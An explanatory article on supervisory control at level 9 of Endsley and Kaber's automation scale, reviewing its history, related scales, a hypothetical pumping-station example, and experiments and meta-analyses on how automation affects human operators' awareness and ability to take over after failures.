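# Supervisory control at level 9 of automation and the limits of human monitoring

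## What is supervisory control, and what does "level 9" mean?

In supervisory control, a computer runs a machine from moment to moment while a person sets the goals, watches what the machine does and steps in when something goes wrong. Power stations, chemical plants and airliners run this way for much of their working time. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment fit together, have written about the arrangement since the 1960s, and several have tried to place it on a scale. Each step on such a scale, called a level of automation, specifies which control functions the person performs and which the machine performs. On the ten-level scale that Mica Endsley and David Kaber published in 1999, supervisory control is level 9, one below the level at which nobody watches. At level 9, the computer generates the options, chooses one and carries it out, while the person watches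 and may intervene.

### From remote arms to control rooms

Supervisory control grew out of the problem of operating remote arms through a time delay. Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, dates the first modern remote arms to about 1945, when Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical linkages that let an operator outside a shielded "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages, and closed-circuit television replaced the window. The operator could then sit any distance away, but distance introduced a delay. An operator who steers continuously through a delay keeps correcting for a position the arm has already left, so operators resorted to making a small move, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up. Laboratory experiments had shown the problem by 1965, and it also occurred on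 a real mission, with the lunar probe Surveyor.

In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan described a way to work around the delay. The operator sends a short instruction, such as an order to grasp an object, and a computer at the far end carries it out using its own sensors. The method also helped when there was no delay, because the remote computer can react to a slipping object sooner than a distant person can.

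Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the same thinking to undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. A fully autonomous robot would have suited the work better, but according to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), the two engineers judged that nobody yet had such a robot or knew how to build one, so they settled on supervisory control as a compromise. Sheridan and Verplank did not expect better computers to make the human's part easier, because some human functions would disappear but the demands on the others would grow.

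By then computers had also reached control rooms and cockpits. The US National Research Council gave supervisory control a chapter in its 1983 report *Research Needs for Human Factors* and held a workshop on it the same year. The workshop's report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describes three waves of research since the Second World War. The first dealt with displays and controls, the second treated person and machine as a single loop in which each responds to the other, and the third dealt with computers that did the controlling themselves. The participants called themselves "neophytes" in this third wave, and they noted that government and industry were adopting the technology whether or not anyone knew how to design for it.

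In the report's strict definition, supervisory control means that a computer closes the control loop: it senses, acts, senses the result and corrects itself, while a person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information. The looser definition also covers a computer that only turns the operator's broad commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary, without checking the results itself. The word "supervisory" comes from the office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The simplest example in the report is an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and presses the button that reopens the closing doors.

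Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from what happened. In most of these systems, supervisors spend most of their time monitoring but are employed mainly to intervene. In their nuclear example, electronic systems trigger the first emergency measures automatically when a reactor departs far from normal, but the operator must take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures from start to finish. The supervisor's job thus consists largely of cases for which nobody could write down the equations or even the criteria of success. Engineers of the time left these cases to people because they thought people handled non-routine situations much better than any computer.

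The supervisor therefore has much responsibility but, on an ordinary day, little to do. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists hazards of this job. Supervisors can be distant from the task in space and time, and their mental workload can be erratic. They can lose skills and may feel that they produce nothing, and responsibility can be spread so thinly that people abandon it. He does not give measurements of how common each hazard is.

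### Four functions, ten levels

Before the 1990s, most designers assigned a task entirely to either a person or a machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes the arrangements in between. It divides control into four functions that occur in almost any task. Monitoring is observing the system and its surroundings to judge their state, generating is working out the options for what to do next, selecting is choosing one, and implementing is carrying it out. Each of the ten levels splits these functions differently between a person and a computer. In the table, "both" means that the two share the function.

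| Level | Name | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3 | Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4 | Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5 | Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6 | Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
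| 7 | Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8 | Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9 | Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The person gives up functions in an uneven order as the level rises. The computer takes over implementing first, at level 3, but the person regains part of it at level 4. At level 7 the person alone selects an option, but only from a list the computer has drawn up. At level 8 the person may add to the list again but no longer selects from it. At level 9 the person only shares in the monitoring and may intervene, and at level 10 the person does neither.

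A supervisor who intervenes at level 9 shifts the system to level 5, decision support. They reject the computer's choice and select something different, either from the computer's options or from their own, and the computer then carries it out. The supervisor therefore has to take over work the system had been doing, just when the system appears to have gone wrong. If the fault also affects the machinery that implements decisions, the supervisor may have to drop to manual control.

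Endsley and Kaber use "supervisory control" more narrowly than Sheridan does. In Sheridan's sense, the supervisor also plans the work and programs the computer beforehand, and many systems from level 3 upwards would meet the 1984 definition. Level 9 describes only the period when the system is running and generates and selects its own actions. From here on, "supervisory control" has this narrower sense.

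### A pumping station at four levels

A hypothetical pumping station drains storm water from a low-lying district. Water collects in a sump, and three pumps can lift it into a river. One pump is running when a storm arrives and the water in the sump begins to rise.

At level 5 the computer lists the options: start a second pump, start both spare pumps, or open a gate to a storage basin. The operator can add her own, such as asking the next station upstream to hold water back. She picks the second pump and the computer starts it. If she has left the room, the list stays on the screen and no pump starts.

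At level 8 the computer draws up the same list and she can still add to it, but the computer picks from it. At level 9 the computer draws up the list, picks the second pump and starts it without consulting her. On most nights, all she sees is a symbol on the display turning green.

Now suppose the level sensor in the sump sticks at 2.0 metres. The computer registers a steady level and starts no more pumps. The real water rises by 6 centimetres a minute and will flood the pump hall at 3.2 metres, which leaves 20 minutes. A separate meter shows more water arriving than the running pumps can lift, so an operator who compares the two readings can work out that the steady level is false. If she then overrides the computer, the station is at level 5, but the computer bases its list of options on the stuck sensor, so the list may contain nothing useful. She would then have to supply the right option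 herself. If she took 15 minutes to notice the mismatch, she has five minutes left to choose, and the pumps need some of that time to take effect.

If the same sensor sticks at level 10, nobody is there to compare the readings, so the station floods unless its designers fitted a second sensor and programmed a response for when the two disagree. Moving from level 9 to level 10 removes a safeguard, but the size of the loss depends on how likely the operator was to notice the fault.

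### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

The operator in that episode needed situation awareness, which Endsley defines as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the pumping station, that would have meant seeing the steady level and the heavy inflow, understanding that they could not both be right, and projecting a flood within minutes. An operator can perceive the information without understanding it or projecting from it. She may have looked at both numbers a dozen times that evening without noticing that they conflicted.

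She would have had a better chance at level 5, because choosing pumps all evening would have required her to follow the flows, which she does not have to do at level 9. After a period of not controlling a system, a person becomes less able to detect a failure and less able to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The two effects are separate, since an alarm may alert an operator to a failure when she still does not understand the state of the plant well enough to act.

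The problem was one reason Endsley and Kaber drew up the scale. By 1999 researchers were discussing intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, which in theory would preserve situation awareness and reduce the effects of a failure. Endsley and Kaber also ran an experiment on that theory.

### The other level 9

A reader who looks up "level 9 automation" will often find something quite different. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report also contained a ten-level scale, and in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the condensed version that most people now cite:

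| Level | What the computer does (condensed scale, 2000) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
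| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At level 9 on this scale, the computer acts and then decides whether to tell the person. The person can hardly supervise, since they may not know that anything has happened. At Endsley and Kaber's level 9, by contrast, the person shares the monitoring, so the system must keep giving them information to monitor. The nearest equivalents on the condensed scale are level 6, if the supervisor can stop an action before it takes effect, and level 7, if they learn of it only afterwards. Readers therefore need to know which scale a writer is using when a system is said to operate "at level 9".

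The condensed list also leaves out much of the original. Johnson and colleagues describe a three-page table with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, and arrows between them showing which act enables the next. The table was built from small elements, among them requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it, and a footnote allowed for further combinations. The condensed list has one line per level, nearly all of them about the computer. The low end changed too. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) summarises the lowest levels of the 1978 scale as ones where the human does the whole job until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. At level 1 of the condensed list, the human also carries out the action.

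The original title also restricted the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", a limit the condensed version drops. A pumping station may start its pumps at level 9 but empty its storage basin at level 5, so on the 1978 terms nobody should give the whole station a single number. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

Even the full 1978 table has no element for stopping, although at level 6 the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which assumes that someone is paying attention and has the means to stop it. Johnson and colleagues had to infer the duty to monitor from how the other elements fit together. Endsley and Kaber made monitoring a separate function, so their scale is better suited to studying supervisors.

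### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and engineers often describe the same arrangements by saying that a human is in the loop, on the loop or out of it, but they use these phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a test based on how the output depends on the human rather than on where the human stands. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that human's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the human can prevent, change or override it.

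The test distinguishes cases that look alike. A clerk who must sign each decision before it takes effect is in the loop, even if she signs mechanically. A clerk who watches the same decisions go out and can recall any of them is on the loop. If both do nothing for an hour, the first halts the process and the second lets every decision through. Decisions also go through when a level 9 supervisor is absent, and nobody can tell from the system's output alone whether the supervisor spent the hour watching carefully or asleep.

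Baum and Laux argue that the condensed scale hides a change in kind by presenting the step from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment. At level 5 the computer needs the person's approval to act, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. On Endsley and Kaber's scale, their test puts the same change between levels 7 and 8. From level 8 the computer proceeds without waiting for the person to select an option or consent to one, which every lower level requires.

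One person can hold several of these positions at once. In an example from the same paper, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The driver is neither in any useful sense for emergency braking, because the braking is over before a person could respond, though someone who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some control over it. Baum and Laux treat a causal position, such as being on the loop, as a precondition of effective oversight, which also requires information, authority and the capacity to act.

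A supervisor can be "on the loop" and "out of the loop" at the same time, because the terms describe different things. "On the loop" describes a person's place in the chain of causes, while "out of the loop", as used in the out-of-the-loop problem, describes their state of mind and skill. For 15 minutes, the operator at the pumping station was on the loop, with every button working, but psychologically out of the loop.

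### The driving levels

For cars, the engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. SAE level 2 is the closest to Endsley and Kaber's level 9. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road throughout and intervene when needed, whether or not the car gives a warning. The match is loose, because in many such cars the driver still decides when to change lanes.

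SAE level 3 has no counterpart in Endsley and Kaber's table. Under certain conditions, the car drives itself and the person may stop watching, but they must take over when the car signals them to. At SAE level 4, the car can reach a safe state, such as a controlled stop, without human help, which puts it at Endsley and Kaber's level 10 while it stays within the conditions it was designed for. SAE level 5 removes those limits. SAE level 2 leaves the driver with a job close to the one at Endsley and Kaber's level 9 out of 10, so a driver who hears that a car is "only level 2" may underestimate how automated it is.

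## What happened when level 9 was tested in the laboratory?

Between 1995 and 2004 Endsley, Kaber and two colleagues published four experiments on what people lose when a computer takes over part of their task. In the first three, participants worked with a computer until it stopped helping and they had to carry on alone. In the fourth, the computer took over a task and handed it back on a schedule. Each experiment included level 9 or an arrangement close to it.

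### Measuring awareness and workload

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures how well someone understood the situation before a failure, which recovery time does not show. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about the state of the task. The participant answers from memory, and the experimenter marks the answers against the simulation's record. Some questions test perception, and others test comprehension or projection.

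Suppose a simulation of the pumping station freezes five minutes after the level sensor sticks at 2.0 metres. An operator who has glanced at the display can say what the sensor reads, which earns her a mark for perception. She can say whether the pumps are keeping up only if she has compared the inflow with the pumps' capacity. She can say when the pump hall will flood only if she has also realised that the water is now at about 2.3 metres, which leaves 15 minutes. If she trusts the sensor, she will probably get the first answer right and the other two wrong.

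SAGAT has a weakness when used to study supervisors, because participants who know that questions are coming have a reason to watch the display closely that an operator on a quiet night shift lacks. The scores may therefore overstate situation awareness in the more automated conditions, where participants have little to do but prepare for the next question.

Researchers usually measure workload by asking participants to rate it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Participants rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the full version, they also compare all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight, so a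 rating of 60 on a scale they picked five times adds 20 points to the total (60 × 5 ÷ 15). The total measures how hard the work felt, but two people can reach the same total for different reasons, such as time pressure for one and frustration for the other.

### Approving someone else's route

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had participants do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. They compared five arrangements, in which participants made the decisions alone, made them with the system's advice, approved the system's decisions before they took effect, could veto its decisions, or had no say. The veto arrangement comes closest to level 9. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

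Participants had lower situation awareness under high automation, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback. They thought the most likely explanation was that people had shifted from active to passive information processing.

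*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the passive role as watching what another controller does, trying to understand it, and agreeing or disagreeing. The person still scans the displays but no longer plans, chooses a response or carries it out. At the pumping station, an operator can agree that starting a second pump looks sensible without working out how much water is arriving, a figure she would need if she had to choose the pump herself.

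Because Endsley and Kiris set the level of control themselves, their experiment is good evidence that automation lowered awareness in this task. It is weaker evidence that low awareness slowed decisions, because the two only occurred together. Participants may have been slow partly because they had not chosen a route for a while, however well they understood the situation.

### Thirty students and a screen of moving targets

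The experiment that accompanied the ten-level scale covered all ten levels. Kaber and Endsley described it in their 1997 paper, two years before the full report. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen, and participants had to eliminate them before they reached it. Participants received a reward for each box they eliminated, a penalty for each one that got through, and nothing for a half-finished elimination. Nobody could eliminate every box, so participants needed a strategy for choosing which to let through.

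Thirty university students each did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute before it came back. The other two trials had no failures but stopped three times for SAGAT questions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Boxes tackled | Most at levels 2 and 3; fewer at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 |
| Boxes missed | Most at level 1; fewest at levels 7 and 8 |
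| Recovery after a failure | Worst after levels 3 and 8 |
| Comprehension | Better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 than at the rest |
| Perception and projection | No significant differences between levels |

Levels 7 and 9 differ in a single function, so comparing them isolates its effect. At level 7 the person selects from the computer's options, and at level 9 the computer selects. Students tackled about as many boxes at both levels, so handing over the choice did not produce a measurable gain in output. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer made the selection, with only a slight improvement in performance.

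Levels 8 and 9 differ only in whether the person helps to draw up the options. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. Level 8 was also one of the two levels after which students recovered worst when the computer dropped out. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that levels 3 and 8 let students line up targets in advance, so they were focused on boxes they planned to deal with later and were slow to deal with what was on the screen.

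This complicates the idea that involvement protects people. Students at level 8 had more to do than students at level 9, yet level 8 stood out for poor recovery. The kind of involvement seems to matter. In the 1999 report, Endsley and Kaber concluded that people benefit most when the computer carries out the actions, but only while everything works. Taking people out of that part of the job harmed their recovery when the system failed. At level 9, the computer carries out all the actions.

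The experiment was small for the number of comparisons it made. Thirty students worked for 40 minutes each, a total of 20 hours, or an average of two hours for each of the ten levels. Only half of that time included failures. A real difference between two levels could easily have gone unnoticed, so the similar output at levels 7 and 9 does not show that the two are equivalent. Failures also came every few minutes, which would have kept students ready for the next one.

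### Interrupting a robot

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), in *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, used a task closer to the origins of supervisory control. Participants worked with a simulated robot that handled plutonium, a job that people must do from a distance. There were only ten participants, again students, but each took part for about 15 hours, so they had far more time to get used to the system than the students who had spent 40 minutes with the moving boxes.

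At level 9 the student watched the robot work and could press a key at any time to halt it and shift control to decision support (level 5). At level 10 the robot did the same work, but the student had no part in it.

When the automation failed, an on-screen message alerted the student, who had to take over. As in the navigation experiment, students had lower situation awareness under high automation. But they recovered faster after working at level 9 than after level 10.

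This is the most useful finding of the four experiments for anyone designing a supervisor's job, because levels 9 and 10 differ only in what the person may do, and that difference changed how quickly students recovered. Kaber, Onal and Endsley suggest that practice was the reason. Students at level 9 had often stepped in during normal running, so they were used to taking control by the time a failure forced them to.

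If they are right, the benefit came from intervening, not merely from being able to. A student at level 9 who never touched the key would have spent the session much as a student at level 10 did, watching a robot work. Supervisors of very reliable systems are usually in that position because they seldom have reason to interrupt. The advantage of level 9 in the experiment may therefore shrink as the automation improves.

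The practice could have helped in two ways. Students may have become quicker at the mechanics of taking over, such as finding the right control and remembering what it did. Or they may have followed the robot more closely because they kept having to decide whether to stop it. If quicker mechanics explain the benefit, an employer could keep supervisors ready with short, regular drills on the controls. If closer attention explains it, drills would do little, and supervisors would need real decisions to make during ordinary shifts. A comparison of recovery times at levels 9 and 10 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

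The pop-up message also limits what the result means. It told students that something had failed and when, so the study timed only what they did once they knew. At the pumping station, the same measure would include the operator's last five minutes but not the 15 she spent noticing the mismatch. The robot study did not test the separate problem of detecting rare faults unaided.

The message also made the failure simple, because participants could see from it that the automation had stopped. A sensor stuck at a plausible value is harder to deal with because the automation keeps working on false information while the display looks normal. The target experiment simplified failure in a similar way, since the computer handed the task to the student for a minute. In both cases participants had to replace missing automation but did not have to work out that the automation was wrong.

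### Automation for part of the time

A designer can also vary automation over time, so that a person does the task by hand for a while and then hands it to the computer. Researchers call this adaptive automation. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined it with the levels on their scale. Participants had a main control task and a monitoring task alongside it. The computer took over the main task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time. The researchers compared these combinations with fully manual control and with full automation.

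Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, describes the design in more detail. Thirty people took part, and their second task was to watch a gauge. Supervisory control was one of five levels tested, along with batch processing, shared control, blended decision making and full automation. The gauge task measured spare attention, since people notice more changes on the gauge when the main task occupies them less.

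The level of automation largely determined how well people performed the main task and how aware they were of its state. People performed best with low-level automation in the form of batch processing, in which the person decides what to do and the computer does it. Intermediate levels produced higher situation awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time under automation had little effect on awareness. It mainly affected how heavy the work felt and how well people monitored the gauge, which they did better when the computer ran the main task for longer.

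That last result is encouraging because the computer freed people's attention, but they used it for another task the researchers had given them, watching gauges. A level 9 supervisor needs to use the freed attention to monitor the automated process, and better gauge-watching does not show that people would do this. A supervisor with a second duty may well get better at that duty while losing track of the automated process.

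The two variables also interacted. Batch processing gave the best performance overall, but not when combined with the schedule that had produced the best overall results. A designer therefore cannot assume that the best level and the best schedule, each identified in separate trials, will work best together, and needs to test the combination itself.

### Did automation raise or lower awareness?

The experiments produced conflicting results on situation awareness. It fell under high automation in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and in the robot study. In the target experiment, however, comprehension was better when the computer selected the options, including at levels 9 and 10. In the 2004 experiment, situation awareness was better at intermediate levels.

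One explanation is the pace of the work. Kaber and Endsley attributed the better comprehension in the target task to a lighter load. Students who had to choose their own targets, often while also helping to plan, had little time to take in the rest of the screen, but they could look around when the computer chose. In a slower task the person already has time to look, so automation frees little time and removes a reason for looking. On this account, automation raises awareness when people are overloaded and otherwise lowers it. This explanation fits the target and navigation results, but testing it properly would require varying the pace of a single task while keeping the level of automation the same.

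The length of the trials may also have mattered. Most people don't lose interest within ten minutes of watching coloured boxes and answering occasional questions. The students who worked with the robot for many hours had more time for their attention to drift.

Endsley has since sided with the earlier finding. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over, as designers make a system more autonomous and reliable. That is a reasonable reading of the navigation and robot experiments, and of supervisory jobs in which little happens for hours. It does not fit the target experiment well, because people with a heavy workload understood more after giving up the choice.

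The results also conflict on whether people who understand the task better recover better. In the navigation task they did. In the target task, students at level 8 were among the best at understanding the priorities when the simulation froze, but among the slowest to take over when the computer failed. In the 2004 study, the levels with higher awareness did not have better performance either. A high SAGAT score is therefore not a substitute for testing whether a supervisor can take over in time.

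### From students to operators

The researchers tested students on simplified tasks, so it is unclear how far the results apply to professional operators. A trained operator knows the plant far better than a student knows the experimental task, which should help with comprehension. But the operator has also seen the automation work correctly for months or years. This builds more trust than a student can develop in an afternoon, and that trust may make the operator slower to doubt the system.

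Other researchers have been cautious too. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that only a few studies had systematically examined how the degree of automation affects people, with "somewhat mixed results", and *Impact of DOA on Human Performance* (2014) later pooled the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning drew on 20 years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control and found that human factors models had been of little use in predicting how people would perform in that setting. They were replying to Kaber, who had become critical of the evidence for predictions based on levels of automation, and they agreed with much of his criticism. Both sides wanted researchers to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

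## Does more automation always make failures harder to handle?

The Endsley and Kaber experiments were too small and too different from one another to show whether automation generally makes failures worse. Christopher Wickens, an aviation psychologist, and his colleagues think the wider research shows that as designers automate more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people lose situation awareness and do worse when the automation fails. They named this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of a computer aid that helps surgeons keep their bearings inside the body. A more automated aid should make the surgeon faster and more accurate while it works, but leave the surgeon in more trouble when it errs.

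Even if more automation makes failures harder to handle, it can still be worthwhile when failures are rare enough for the routine gains to outweigh the added damage. Suppose that moving the pumping station from level 5 to level 9 saves €1,000 a year in ordinary running but adds €20,000 to the damage from each failure. The move pays if failures happen less than once every 20 years on average. It is harder to find out whether the move really adds to the damage from each failure, and by how much.

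### Pooling 18 experiments

Wickens's group uses the degree of automation, which depends on which stages of a task a machine covers and how fully it covers each one. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The degree rises when the machine covers later stages, covers more stages, or does more within one. Systems can be ranked by degree, but the distance between them can't be measured, and some pairs can't be ranked, such as complete automation of the analysis and slight automation of the choice.

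Wickens and colleagues tested the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. Two conditions received different result ranks only if their results differed by a statistically significant amount. If three degrees of automation all differed significantly in performance, they received ranks 1, 2 and 3. If only the most automated one was significantly better, the ranks were 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

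Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. The first case above gives a tau of 1 and the second about 0.82. The meta-analysis averaged the taus across experiments and used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
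| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. A one-tailed test is defensible when researchers have committed to a direction beforehand. A two-tailed test would double the p values, leaving only the benefit to routine performance below the usual threshold of .05. Five of the nine experiments on returning to manual control found worse performance after higher automation. The experiment with the moving boxes, the only one to cover Endsley and Kaber's whole scale, had a tau of almost zero on that measure.

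The averages also don't measure how large the differences are. A delay of half a second and a delay of half a minute get the same rank if both are significant, so the pumping station's owner cannot tell from a tau of −.337 whether the extra damage is €200 or €20,000. The method may also understate the trend, because it treats every non-significant difference as a tie, and small experiments produce many non-significant differences.

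### From analysis to choice

The meta-analysis found the sharpest contrast between automation that helps a person understand a situation and automation that helps choose what to do. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds, the average tau for routine performance rose to +.68, and the average for performance after a return to manual control fell to −.90. The proposed explanation is that people remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are told, so an operator who chooses the actions has the state of the system in mind when the automation stops.

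The correlation of −.90 is strong, but only two of those six experiments measured a return to manual control. The same three researchers ran both, with students as participants. The boundary is plausible and fits Endsley and Kiris's account of active and passive processing, but it needs more support than two experiments from one group.

At the pumping station, automation short of the boundary would calculate that the inflow exceeds the pumps' capacity, display the time left before a flood, and leave the operator to decide what to do. A system that recommends a second pump is past the boundary, and level 9 is well past it. The six experiments therefore suggest that a level 9 supervisor is badly placed to take over, but they do not show how much worse off she is than an operator at level 5, whose computer also suggests actions.

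The meta-analysis found no degree of automation without drawbacks, and it questioned the common advice that medium levels are best. Where a person may have to resume control, it recommended keeping that person at least partly involved in both choosing and carrying out actions. A level 9 supervisor does neither, except when intervening.

### The professionals

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that any of this carries over to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they picked out the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students.

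| Participants | Routine performance | Return to manual control | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning drone routes | −.816 | Not measured | 0 |
| Military personnel in futuristic drone scenarios | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | Not measured | Not measured |

Only the pilots did better at routine work with more automation, and no group handled failures worse. In the route-planning experiment, more automation went with worse routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that designers of power stations have little reason to rely on it.

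The table shows a gap in the evidence more than it refutes the effect. A zero means the experiment found no significant difference, which is the usual result of a small experiment. The route-planning experiment had six participants, and the other drone experiment had three in each automation condition. Only one of the four experiments, with 20 air traffic controllers, tested a return to manual control. The controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, though the difference was not significant (p = .14).

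In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) also reanalysed their own data from experiments in nuclear control room simulators. In one experiment, from 2009, the automation came close to level 9. It took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent reactor power and did basic monitoring, while the operators helped when systems failed. Process experts pressed a button whenever they judged that a crew had lost track. The researchers combined these judgements with performance data, video and interviews, and flagged 17 probable out-of-the-loop events, against 127 cases in which operators were in the loop. After specialists examined the 17 events, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected damage to performance was absent.

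The automation was highly capable throughout that experiment, so there was no less automated condition to compare it with. The operators were experts on reactors but had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so they had not had years to build up trust in it.

A 2002 experiment in a French simulator did vary how much the written procedures that operators follow were automated. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014) but had no detectable effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. They were mostly engineers according to one of the slides, although the summary table lists them as licensed operators.

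### Eight crews and a stuck valve

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) is the fullest test of the lumberjack effect among professionals. Eight licensed crews of three carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. A computer system helped them test the plant's pressure relief system. Every crew used it in four versions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. In each scenario a valve in the relief system failed, and the researchers measured how the crew coped.

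More automation did not make crews significantly worse at handling the failure, nor did it reduce their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall.

The rise in awareness is weaker than its reported effect size suggests. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, which appear to describe the same experiment, give F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05 and an effect size of .30, but that effect size comes from a test for a steady trend across the four versions. The standard formula, applied to the overall F value, gives about .11. By the same formula, the effects were larger for the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty (.20) and of how well they cooperated with the automation (.41). Both sets of ratings got worse as automation increased, though the crews performed just as well.

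Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the out-of-the-loop problem directly. They argued that the experiment had too few crews and that, without a measure of routine performance, it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. They also objected to the measure of awareness. After the scenario had ended, operators rated how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what SAGAT questions test.

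Their remaining objection was that the valve broke while the computer aid kept working, and a good aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect should have removed the aid or made it give bad advice.

In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer the objections one by one and keep their sceptical conclusion. In their slides, they had already defended the measure of awareness by pointing out that it responded to changes in the scenarios. They had also noted that experiments with similar methods in the same laboratory had found the effects they tested for.

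The objection about the valve is only partly convincing. When the level sensor at the pumping station sticks, the computer works as designed and the hall still floods, which an accident investigator would count as a failure of the automated system. But the stuck sensor gives the computer a false reading, whereas the broken valve left the procedure aid as useful as before, so the crews never had to notice an error in the aid.

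In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed distinguishing between types of automation failure. In an elementary failure, part of the automation stops working. In a systemic failure, the automation works as designed but receives false data or is used in a situation its logic does not fit. They separated both from breakdowns that arise because the design does not suit its users. Most laboratory experiments use elementary failures. Fifteen commentaries followed, and some pointed out that nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to each type of failure.

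### Why the results differ

Low statistical power explains a good deal. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call large. A moderate harmful effect would usually go undetected. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small, and they may be right, but their experiment cannot distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one. A Bayesian analysis could help by measuring how strongly the data favour no effect over an effect of a specified size.

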